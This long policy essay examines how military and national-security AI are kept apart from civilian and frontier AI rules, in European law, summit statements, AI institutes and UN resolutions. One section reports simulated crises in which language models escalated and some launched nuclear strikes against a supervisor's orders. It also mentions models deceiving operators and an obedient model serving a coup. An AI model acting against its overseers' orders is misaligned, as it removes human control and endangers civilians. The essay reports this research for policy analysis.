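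Defenders can also reply that existing law is enough. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, considers this "largely correct" for autonomous weapons, because AI does not change what the law requires of states, but still finds gaps, notably in intelligence work. More than 50 countries have endorsed the US-led political declaration on military AI, whose principles are meant for states' "military organizations". The declaration therefore does not cover the CIA, which is not a military organization, even when the agency uses AI to identify targets for a military strike. This gap is in military AI governance, and governments could close it by extending the declaration, without changing any civilian law.

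Defenders of separation can argue that companies already guard against the weaponisation of civilian AI. Boulanin and colleagues found that developers of the most advanced models routinely take measures against misuse, though inconsistently and with uneven openness about their methods, and concluded that self-governance will not be sufficient. They recommend government support for safer development practices and better coordination between international organisations, which would not require a single set of rules for civilian and military AI.

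### Weapons campaigners and the two European exclusions

In 2023, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, joined the non-profit law centre ECNL in opposing the exclusions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention while both texts were still under negotiation. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023) announced their joint position on 22 August.

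*What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, by Fanucci and Connolly, argues that a weapons campaign should care about civilian law because much military AI is not a weapon. Its examples include face recognition at borders to detect enemy infiltrators, software that sorts job applications for defence agencies, and training tools for military personnel. The CCW talks do not cover these systems, and the two European texts were about to exclude them too.

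A recruitment tool could reject qualified women whether a bank or a defence ministry used it. Fanucci and Connolly therefore asked why a military purpose should remove the duty to assess a system's impact. They demanded that military, defence and national security AI receive no blanket exemptions and undergo risk and impact assessments before and during use.

Some critics of the exclusions conceded that each state could still set rules for its own excluded AI systems, but objected that these rules would differ between countries while the effects of defence policy cross borders. They wanted a common minimum, including mandatory human rights impact assessments. Defenders could answer that the EU and the Council of Europe lacked the authority to impose such a minimum on armies. That answer is stronger for weapons than for a defence ministry's hiring software, which resembles any other employer's.

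EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and four other organisations endorsed the amendments in ECNL's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems*. Two months before governments adopted the Council of Europe convention, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) called on them to reject blanket exemptions. Both the Act and the convention kept their exclusions. Hoxtell later judged that the convention's exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity would probably limit its effect.

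After reviewing court decisions, ECNL concluded in *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* that governments can easily stretch the definition of national security. It also helped shape the chapter on law enforcement and public security in the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*, which advises officials on applying existing human rights standards to AI. The handbook supports the defenders' point that those standards still bind security agencies, but as guidance it cannot replace the duties that the exclusions removed.

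### Military systems that reach civilian life

The AI Act applies to a military system as soon as someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even briefly. Critics object that its developers have already made the important choices by then. Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that military systems are designed around surveillance and "treating people as potential threats", and that tools built to detect terrorism are routinely repurposed to monitor street activism. Slijper of the peace organisation PAX fears that systems trained on classified or biased data will fail EU standards when put to civilian use.

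Besliu illustrates the concern with two projects funded by the European Defence Fund. The official figures come from the Fund's *FaRADAI* (2022) and *EU-GUARDIAN* (2022).

| | FaRADAI | EU-GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU contribution | €18,498,239 | €13,454,545 |
| Planned duration | 42 months | 36 months |
| Coordinator | CERTH, a Greek research centre | Indra, a Spanish defence and technology company |
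| Members | 35 | 10 |
| Aim | AI that adapts to new conditions at reasonable cost, without experts | AI that automates much of the response to cyberattacks |
| Type of work | Research and studies | Research, studies and design |

The EU agreed to cover the full estimated cost of both projects. Together they account for less than 0.5 per cent of the fund, which has nearly €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*.

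The techniques also have civilian uses. A method for recognising tanks from a few images might also recognise shoplifters, and software that defends a military network could defend a hospital's. FaRADAI's members include the missile maker MBDA, several universities and the ship-tracking company MarineTraffic, so people who work on civilian products took part in the research. Besliu reports that Indra and another FaRADAI member, the German company Hensoldt, both develop dual-use AI, and that neither explained what stops data and tools from passing between their military and civilian work.

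The misuse feared here has not been shown to have happened. Besliu reports no case in which results from either project reached civilian users, let alone harmed them. Hensoldt says nobody has deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Indra's *FaRADAI* describes the project as a research basis for technology that industry could adopt in future systems. The project was due to finish on 31 May 2026, according to ASSETS+'s *Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence*, so any products may be years away.

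The military exclusion may also matter less during development than the critics suggest. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, whether the laboratory is civilian or military. But a company building a high-risk civilian product knows it will have to document its data and tests, so it has a reason to keep records from the beginning. The Act gives a defence contractor no such reason unless it plans civilian sales.

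Slijper's example of face recognition is better documented, but it shows security agencies adopting commercial products, not military projects later entering civilian life. Clearview AI reportedly works closely with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence has used software from the company Corsight, together with Google Photos, to help identify potential targets.

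Fanucci and Connolly cite Pegasus, spyware that its maker sold to governments nominally for national security and defence. Governments used it against journalists, lawyers and dissidents. This documented abuse shows how little a security label restrains the buyer, but it is not evidence that military AI becomes unsafe when a civilian organisation adopts it.

Defenders reply that the Act formally closes the gap, because a military system without adequate records cannot pass its assessment and so may not be put to high-risk civilian use. This safeguard depends on regulators enforcing the rule, and the reply will be stronger once those duties start for stand-alone systems in December 2027.

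### Governments as users of frontier models

Those who drafted the frontier AI agreements were thinking mainly of criminals, terrorists and models that escape control. Boulanin and colleagues similarly define misuse as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful, which excludes military use under a contract. Megivern, a fellow at the US think tank Defense Priorities, called military AI "the elephant in the room" at the 2024 Seoul summit.

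The research group Forethought makes this case most directly in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. It predicts that governments will use the most powerful AI in areas where they alone hold power: the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. Outside checks are weak in these areas because contracts often forbid the AI company to keep any data on how the customer uses its model, and legislatures often lack access and expertise.

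Replacing people with AI could remove another check. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. A model trained to obey would not refuse, so Forethought warns that even a perfectly aligned model would be catastrophic if it served someone staging a coup. Tests for loss of control would not detect this danger, because the model would be working as its operator wished.

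As evidence that governments are already such users, Forethought cites reports that US forces used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in Iran. It also cites an executive order that gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This evidence and the state-linked cyber operations that Bengio and colleagues list make it likely that states will use the best models in dangerous settings. The evidence does not establish that states are the most likely source of catastrophe, and the coup scenario is a forecast.

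*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) makes a narrower case about weapons. It argues that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus, which leaves threats from states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help to cause a pandemic but give no details on chemical weapons or improvised explosives, which involve different technical steps. The paper's evidence is about what companies test, and it gives no example of a state using a model to build such a weapon. Hersman and Nelson also want governments to share classified intelligence with the companies, so they see states as necessary partners as well as threats.

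*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI's safety framework did not call for any evaluation of a model's usefulness for lethal autonomous weapons. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary announced a planned protocol with China to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. That aim would not restrict either government's own use of these models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm.

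Some researchers add that the models are not safe enough for this work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers who could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated early on, although peaceful actions remained more common and nuclear strikes were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found cases in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, a problem that better reasoning did not solve.

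The models in both studies are now well behind the frontier, and a role-play has no staff officers or lawyers to object. The actions available to the models also affect the results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a later simulation of nuclear crises, 10 of the 30 available actions are nuclear signals, threats or strikes. Experiments like these reveal a kind of failure that armed forces should test for, but they can't show how often it would happen in a real headquarters.

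War may also make governments less careful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that non-great-power conflicts make governments more likely to deploy misaligned systems. This is plausible, since a government under attack has less time for testing, but the hypothesis alone doesn't show that it happens.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) agree that foundation models are entering military use without adequate safety standards, but they blame how AI companies define safety. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts measured such risks, and democratic institutions decided which were acceptable. Nobody has set comparable limits for AI, so the companies in effect choose their own.

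Khlaaf and Myers West therefore want military AI to meet the established safety standards for defence systems. This partly supports separation, because it suggests that the military track already has better standards than the frontier agreements. But armed forces are adopting AI models without applying those standards properly, which weakens the case for separation.

Defenders of separation have good reason to concentrate on non-state actors when the danger is a biological or chemical weapon, because a state with its own weapons laboratories gains less from a model's advice than a lone attacker does. That reasoning does not apply to surveillance or targeting, where a state already has the data and the weapons, and a model lets it act much faster.

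They can also say that safety tests protect people whoever the customer is. If a company fixes a model's tendency to deceive its operators before release, an army that buys the model benefits too, as long as it uses the version the company tested. A model that a defence laboratory retrains on secret data, or builds itself, would need its own tests.

Stricter rules could also put a military at a disadvantage. Rosen reports that Kenneth Payne, a member of an international commission on military AI, argues that if AI gives adversaries a decisive advantage, the most responsible course may be to add nothing to existing law. Forethought takes this concern seriously and prefers safeguards that do little to slow adoption.

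Even governments that wanted to include their armed forces in an AI agreement would struggle to check one another's compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. A drone can look the same from outside whether a person or a model chose its target, so a government could break a promise about frontier models without anyone noticing.

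## The case that the two tracks already overlap

Supporters of the third position accept that the exclusions are real but dispute how far they keep weapons and frontier AI apart. They argue that much of the civilian track already concerns weapons and national security. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a nerve agent, and government institutes that test the same models also work with defence departments. In late 2026 a US intelligence agency reportedly asked AI companies to stop a line of research. The military track has taken up the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which also worries the governments at the frontier AI summits.

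### National security in the Bletchley testing statement

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft held a smaller session on how to test frontier models. China had signed the summit's declaration but was not listed as a participant in this session.

*Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, records an agreement to work together on testing the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Governments recognised that they have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

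The statement does not define national security risks. The term could cover a terrorist using a model to plan an attack, or a foreign intelligence service using one to break into a ministry's computers. A government's own use of a model fits less well, because the statement describes governments as protecting against these risks and preserves their "responsibilities and competences" for doing so. At Bletchley, national security was therefore a reason to examine companies' models, whereas the AI Act exempts systems on national security grounds.

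One sentence could still apply to a defence ministry, because it gives "deployers and users" a share of the responsibility for using frontier AI safely and makes no exception for governments. But it doesn't specify what that responsibility requires.

### Weapons and cyberattacks in the EU's Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Those who led work on its section on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

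Two of the four risks that every signatory has to consider involve weapons or attacks. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making it much easier for malicious actors to start or by greatly increasing the harm they could achieve. The increase in harm is more relevant to states that already have weapons laboratories.

The chapter describes cyber offence in the same two ways and gives the automated discovery of software flaws as an example. It does not limit either risk to non-state actors, although it makes that distinction elsewhere, defining "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. A company could therefore count a hostile government among the malicious actors, but is unlikely to include its own military customers.

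The chapter lists public security, but not national security, among the types of risk that companies must consider. This wording keeps the code within the EU's powers. A nerve agent attack would threaten both public and national security, so the EU can ask companies to guard against it as a public security risk without claiming authority over armies.

Some other parts of the code come closer to covering the state's own conduct. When signatories look for further risks, they draw on a list of examples that includes "concentration of power". A company could reasonably consider under that heading whether its model would help a government suppress its opponents. However, this is one example in a long list, while signatories must always assess the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, which probably excludes most uses of a model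 in a distant war.

### The defence and security ties of the AI institutes

The UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's focus changed less than the new name suggests, because the testing statement at Bletchley had already put national security first among the areas to examine.

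The UK government announced at the same time that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* also lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners, and describes a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

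The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). That is possible, but the partnership alone doesn't establish it. Testers need defence scientists' knowledge of how chemical weapons work to judge whether a model's instructions would succeed. The same scientists could also use the test results to choose models for the armed forces.

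The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members include the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the commerce secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and that more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce by May 2026.

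CAISI chairs the taskforce and acts as the "central hub" for testing models across the US government, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which it will evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

These ties are good evidence of overlap, since civilian officials and defence specialists study the same models for the same dangers, but they are weaker evidence that anyone limits military use. The experts behind the European Commission's safety chapter remarked in passing that the UK institute "does not even have regulation to enforce", and the new US agreements are with companies, not the Defense Department.

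### Weapons of mass destruction in the REAIM Blueprint

The overlap also exists on the military track. The Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), stresses the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction "by state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military* lists this among the new details since the first REAIM summit. It also reports that 96 countries, including the United States and China, sent government representatives to the South Korea summit.

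Four months earlier in the same city, ministers at the AI summit had expressed a similar concern about frontier models, but only in relation to non-state actors. The Blueprint names states as well, but it still concerns proliferation, which usually means the spread of weapons to those who do not have them. A nuclear power that used AI to modernise its arsenal could therefore argue that this part of the text did not apply.

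The next part of the paragraph does apply to nuclear powers. It calls human control and involvement "especially crucial" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters for frontier AI because it extends the principle from launching a missile to advising the person who decides. If officers used a language model to summarise radar warnings for a president, the principle would require people to stay involved at that stage too.

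The Blueprint also names cyber operations as a military use that deserves particular attention, so it shares a second subject with the EU's code. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the code calls on its developer to assess the risk that attackers will use it, while the Blueprint calls on a state whose cyber forces use such a model to do so responsibly and lawfully.

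Yet REAIM's Blueprint does not connect its work to the frontier AI summits. Its paragraph on related initiatives mentions the CCW experts, the US-led political declaration, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament, and says these efforts should complement one another. It does not mention Bletchley or the Seoul AI summit, except perhaps in a general reference to "other fora". *Pathways to Action* (2026), from the third REAIM summit, builds on the Blueprint and calls for steps to put its principles into practice.

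### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in some forms of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages secret, while testing unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google, told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

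The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, then asked the companies to pause this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites anonymous sources who say OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

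On 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made the discoveries. The agencies said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement that neither announced nor denied a pause. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

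They also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such decisions. The two positions are compatible, because a company can think a pause unwise and still accept that the government may ask for one.

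According to Geo News, the NSA is considering measures beyond a pause: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Mandatory clearances would be the government's most stringent restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian expects the new effort to fail as well, because foreign companies would still be free to do the restricted research.

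This is the most direct evidence for the third position. The companies made their findings through safety testing before release, which is typical of the civilian track, and a security agency then sought limits on the frontier work itself. There may be other cases. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not identify the models affected.

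However, all the reported limits apply to companies and their customers. None would restrict the NSA's own code-breaking, and seeing new findings first could help the agency with that work. A weakness that exposes an American bank's transfers might also expose a foreign government's messages.

### Whom the rules restrain

| Who is restrained | From what | By which instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | Releasing models without outside tests | Bletchley testing statement (political) |
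| Companies that signed the EU code | Selling a model in the EU before judging its weapons and cyber risks acceptable | Code of Practice (voluntary, but a way to meet legal duties) |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Keeping new models from government testers until release | Agreements with CAISI |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | AI research on breaking encryption | Reported NSA request (unpublished) |
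| States and others that endorse the Blueprint | Letting AI contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction | REAIM Blueprint (non-binding) |
| Nuclear-armed states that endorse the Blueprint | Removing people from decisions on nuclear use | REAIM Blueprint (non-binding) |

Four of the six rows restrain companies, and the danger they address is mainly what someone else might do with the companies' models or discoveries. Only the last row clearly limits how a state may use AI with weapons it already has. It comes from the military track, so it does not show that civilian agreements restrain armed forces.

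In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as "cyber weapons" and said that the companies releasing them had to be "careful and thoughtful", according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). A senior defence official was thus treating a commercial model as a kind of weapon, which supports the third position, but he too placed the duty of care on the companies.

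The third position is therefore right that the two tracks share subjects, people and knowledge. Both deal with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and defence specialists help civilian institutes test frontier models. The position is a much less convincing answer to critics who worry about governments' own use of AI. Under the exclusions, civilian regulators cannot govern armies and intelligence services, which can still influence civilian AI.

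Shared testing could make military use more likely. Suppose CAISI found that a new model could plan an attack on a power grid without help. The developer might block such requests from ordinary customers. The Defense Department, as a member of the taskforce, could learn of the result and want the model for its own cyber forces. The Blueprint would call for the department to follow international law, and nothing else in the table would restrict its use of the model.

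## Whether the exclusions caused the split or recorded it

The three positions on separation disagree first about whether the exclusions caused the division between weapons and frontier AI or only recorded one that governments already wanted. If the exclusions caused it, governments could do much to end it by rewriting a few clauses. Rewriting them would change little if governments already wanted the division, because they would find other ways to keep the subjects apart.

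The exclusions did not create the talks on weapons, which began earlier. It is harder to judge whether the exclusions set the boundary between those talks and work on frontier AI, and whether they keep the two separate today.

### Weapons talks before civilian rules

CCW states agreed in 2013 to hold their first meetings on autonomous weapons, more than seven years before the Commission proposed the AI Act and ten years before Bletchley. No civilian AI law existed then that could have excluded weapons. Boulanin and colleagues write that researchers and officials who discussed AI and international security long focused almost entirely on military uses. According to their November 2025 study, civilian AI received more attention only in the previous three years, mainly because of generative AI.

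The dates prove less about the newer parts of the military track. The first REAIM summit, in February 2023, came almost two years after the Commission proposed to exempt military systems, and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI nine months after its first general resolution on civilian AI. In principle, governments could have started these military forums because the civilian ones had left armed forces out.

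The subject of the 2024 resolution appears to have come from diplomatic talks on military AI rather than from the civilian texts. Its sponsors had hosted the first two REAIM summits, where the debate on military AI had already widened beyond autonomous weapons. The civilian texts may still have influenced how the sponsors worded the resolution's scope.

### The same border at the United Nations

The EU and the Council of Europe can both cite limits on their powers, in the Council's case under its 1949 Statute. The UN General Assembly has no comparable limit, yet it has also separated civilian from military AI. Articles 10 and 11 of the UN Charter let it discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, including disarmament, and it regularly adopts resolutions on weapons.

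The separation appears in UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 of March 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The resolution excludes military AI by defining such systems, for its own purposes, as systems in the non-military domain. According to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

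ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, objected that blanket military and national security exemptions are inconsistent with international law. It also argued that demands for safe and trustworthy AI should apply to military uses at least as much as to civilian ones, and that no standard exists for telling the two apart when a system is dual-use. The legal objection is the weakest, because leaving a subject out of a non-binding resolution does not release anyone from existing law. The point about dual-use systems is stronger, because a hospital and an army can use the same frontier model.

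The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (September 2024) gained its military exclusion during negotiations. The first draft, dated 1 April, had no general exclusion, but one passage proposed promoting standards on "non-military AI safety" developed through the AI safety summits. UN drafters therefore already associated the summits with civilian AI five months after Bletchley.

In June, Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* noted references to the "non-military domain" among the revision's new elements. One of these references concerned efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. In the adopted Compact, the United Nations moved the phrase to the opening statement of goals, where it limits every commitment in the text, including those on internet access and data.

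The Compact does not define the term. On a mailing list about UN digital policy, Karakhanyan and another participant asked whether the military domain included national security interests, intelligence operations or an army's actions against civil unrest. On its face, the term is narrower than the European exclusions because it does not mention national security. A civilian intelligence agency's use of AI could therefore fall within the Compact, though governments might dispute that.

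World leaders adopted the Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, whose main text does discuss autonomous weapons and military AI. They were willing to address civilian and military AI in one resolution as long as each had its own part.

The negotiations on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue followed a similar course in 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations with governments, had no military exclusion and envisaged a panel that would give early warning of fast-moving AI technologies. In June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Compact. The third revision, issued on 24 June, limited the new resolution itself to that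 domain. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists this as an addition. In July the United Nations extended the limit to everything the two bodies do, and the Assembly kept that wording in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Date | UN text | What it leaves out |
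|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | Military AI, by definition |
| April 2024 | Compact, first draft | No general exclusion |
| June 2024 | Compact, second revision | Military AI, in particular passages |
| September 2024 | Compact, as adopted | The military domain, throughout |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | Civilian AI |
| February 2025 | Panel and Dialogue, elements paper | No exclusion |
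| June 2025 | Panel and Dialogue, second revision | No exclusion of its own; notes the Compact's limit |
| June 2025 | Panel and Dialogue, third revision | Military AI, from the resolution |
| July 2025 | Panel and Dialogue, fourth revision | Military AI, from the two bodies' activities too |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | The same as the fourth revision |

On the military side, UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, has the opposite exclusion and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Its list of the stages in an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning, matches the Compact's almost word for word, so the resolution was evidently written with knowledge of the civilian texts and borrowed from their language.

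The UN General Assembly's military resolution extends beyond weapons to "systems that support military operations", which would include a frontier model that helps officers plan an attack. The UN's boundary between military and civilian AI therefore depends on use, and the same model can fall on both sides. A civilian product that an armed group turns into a weapon is hard to classify because its use is no longer civilian.

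Nothing obliged the Assembly to leave military AI out of these texts, so they are better evidence of what governments want than the European exclusions are. Even some governments open to military rules evidently wanted, or at least accepted, separate texts for civilian and military AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the panel and Dialogue, and according to Bruun and colleagues, both were among the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.

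Developing countries had their own priorities for the civilian texts. At the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, made a joint statement with China that called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). They asked for training, finance and access to technology, and did not mention military AI. Some members had shown interest in the subject elsewhere. The Philippines and Sierra Leone, for example, had co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

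European influence may still have contributed. The EU's 27 members also negotiate at the UN, and by March 2024 they had agreed on the AI Act's exclusion. But the United States, which is not subject to EU treaties, led the first of these resolutions. If governments had simply copied the European clause into UN texts, the first draft of the Compact and the first paper on the panel would probably have contained it.

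### Why governments wanted a border

To say that governments preferred separation does not explain why they did. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

The simplest explanation for the exclusions is habit. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already excluded defence and state security, and the rules that replaced it exclude national security. If lawmakers were following this pattern, the AI Act would have excluded such uses whatever happened in Geneva or at Bletchley. Habit explains the security exclusion that the member states added in 2021 better than it explains the Commission's original proposal, which exempted only military AI. Habit in EU law also cannot explain the exclusion in the US-led UN resolution.

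The weapons talks in Geneva require consensus, so any party can block a wider mandate. One would therefore expect the talks to stay narrow and governments wanting more to go elsewhere. Both have happened, with long disputes over definitions in Geneva and broader consultations in New York. Bruun and colleagues report that some governments like the General Assembly because all states have missions in New York and its decisions do not require consensus, although most still thought in 2025 that Geneva was the best forum for autonomous weapons.

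But the rule does not explain why the Assembly also divided the subjects. In December 2025 it adopted its resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 and its resolution on military AI by 167 to 5. Majorities that large could have put civilian and military AI in one text over a few states' objections.

Sponsors who wanted unanimous support for a civilian text may have left out military AI because including it would have forced a vote. The Assembly adopted both resolution 78/265 and the terms for the panel and Dialogue without a vote, while the 2025 military resolutions drew votes against from Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States, among others. That motive would explain why the limits became stricter as the negotiations neared their end, though the drafts do not show who asked for the changes or why.

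Separate ministries and groups of experts would produce a division even if nobody intended one. A government's disarmament diplomats would write the military texts, and its digital or development officials would write the civilian ones. UN procedure fits this explanation well, since the military resolutions go through the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, while resolution 79/325 went straight to the full Assembly under an agenda item on strengthening the UN system.

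The supporting offices also differ. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agencies for culture and telecommunications, led the secretariat for the first Global Dialogue. Military AI is on the agenda of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Assembly also chose Geneva for its 2026 exchanges on military AI, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments wanted to use the expertise built up there over a decade of weapons talks.

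Routine alone, however, would not have required an express exclusion, because officials in separate forums can ignore each other's subject without writing that their resolution "does not touch" it. Someone wanted that sentence in June 2025 and wanted it strengthened in July. It may have been a disarmament diplomat protecting the existing talks, which would support this explanation, or a government protecting its armed forces from scrutiny, which would not.

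Because of their rivalry, the United States and China can be expected to keep military AI off the agenda of meetings they attend together, and to avoid commitments in military forums as well. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes states as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which each fears falling behind its competitors if it accepts a limit that they do not. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final declaration, compared with more than 60 at each of the earlier summits, and neither the United States nor China signed.

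This explains weak commitments better than the border. In 2024 the United States led the civilian resolution and also voted for the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2025, under a new administration, it voted against both military resolutions and rejected the Global Dialogue. The Inquirer reported that the US delegate later objected to the scientific panel too, saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. A government that used the border mainly to shield its armed forces would have less reason to oppose the civilian bodies, which cannot examine those forces.

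Ariga also finds that the deepest division is within military AI governance itself, between governments that want to deploy AI quickly and those that want safeguards first. That division would remain even if every exclusion in civilian AI rules disappeared.

No single cause explains all the texts. Limits on powers and legal habit explain much of the European wording. At the UN, the wish to avoid a vote and the division of work between officials fit the evidence best. Rivalry may have mattered more at Bletchley, where the hosts wanted China to attend.

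### Whether the exclusions keep the subjects apart today

An exclusion that at first only recorded what governments wanted can later restrict them. The clearest evidence would be a case where governments rejected a proposal to discuss weapons and frontier AI together because an exclusion forbade it.

The negotiations on the Compact come closest to showing that an exclusion caused the split, since SIPRI found that their scope largely excluded the weaponisation of civilian AI. But governments were writing the Compact's military limit during those same negotiations, so the limit may have resulted from their reluctance to discuss the subject rather than caused it.

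The Compact's effect on later work is clearer. In June 2025 negotiators cited its limit in their draft on the panel and Dialogue, then used its wording to limit the two bodies themselves. The Compact did not make such a limit automatic, since the February paper had done without it, but anyone who wanted to leave military AI out could now cite a text that all governments had accepted.

The exclusion limits what the panel can write about. Resolution 79/325 lets the panel write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", but a brief on how armies use frontier models would be outside its mandate. A brief on how well these models find software flaws would probably be allowed, even though military hackers could use the same ability. The exclusion would most affect what that brief could say about who might use the ability.

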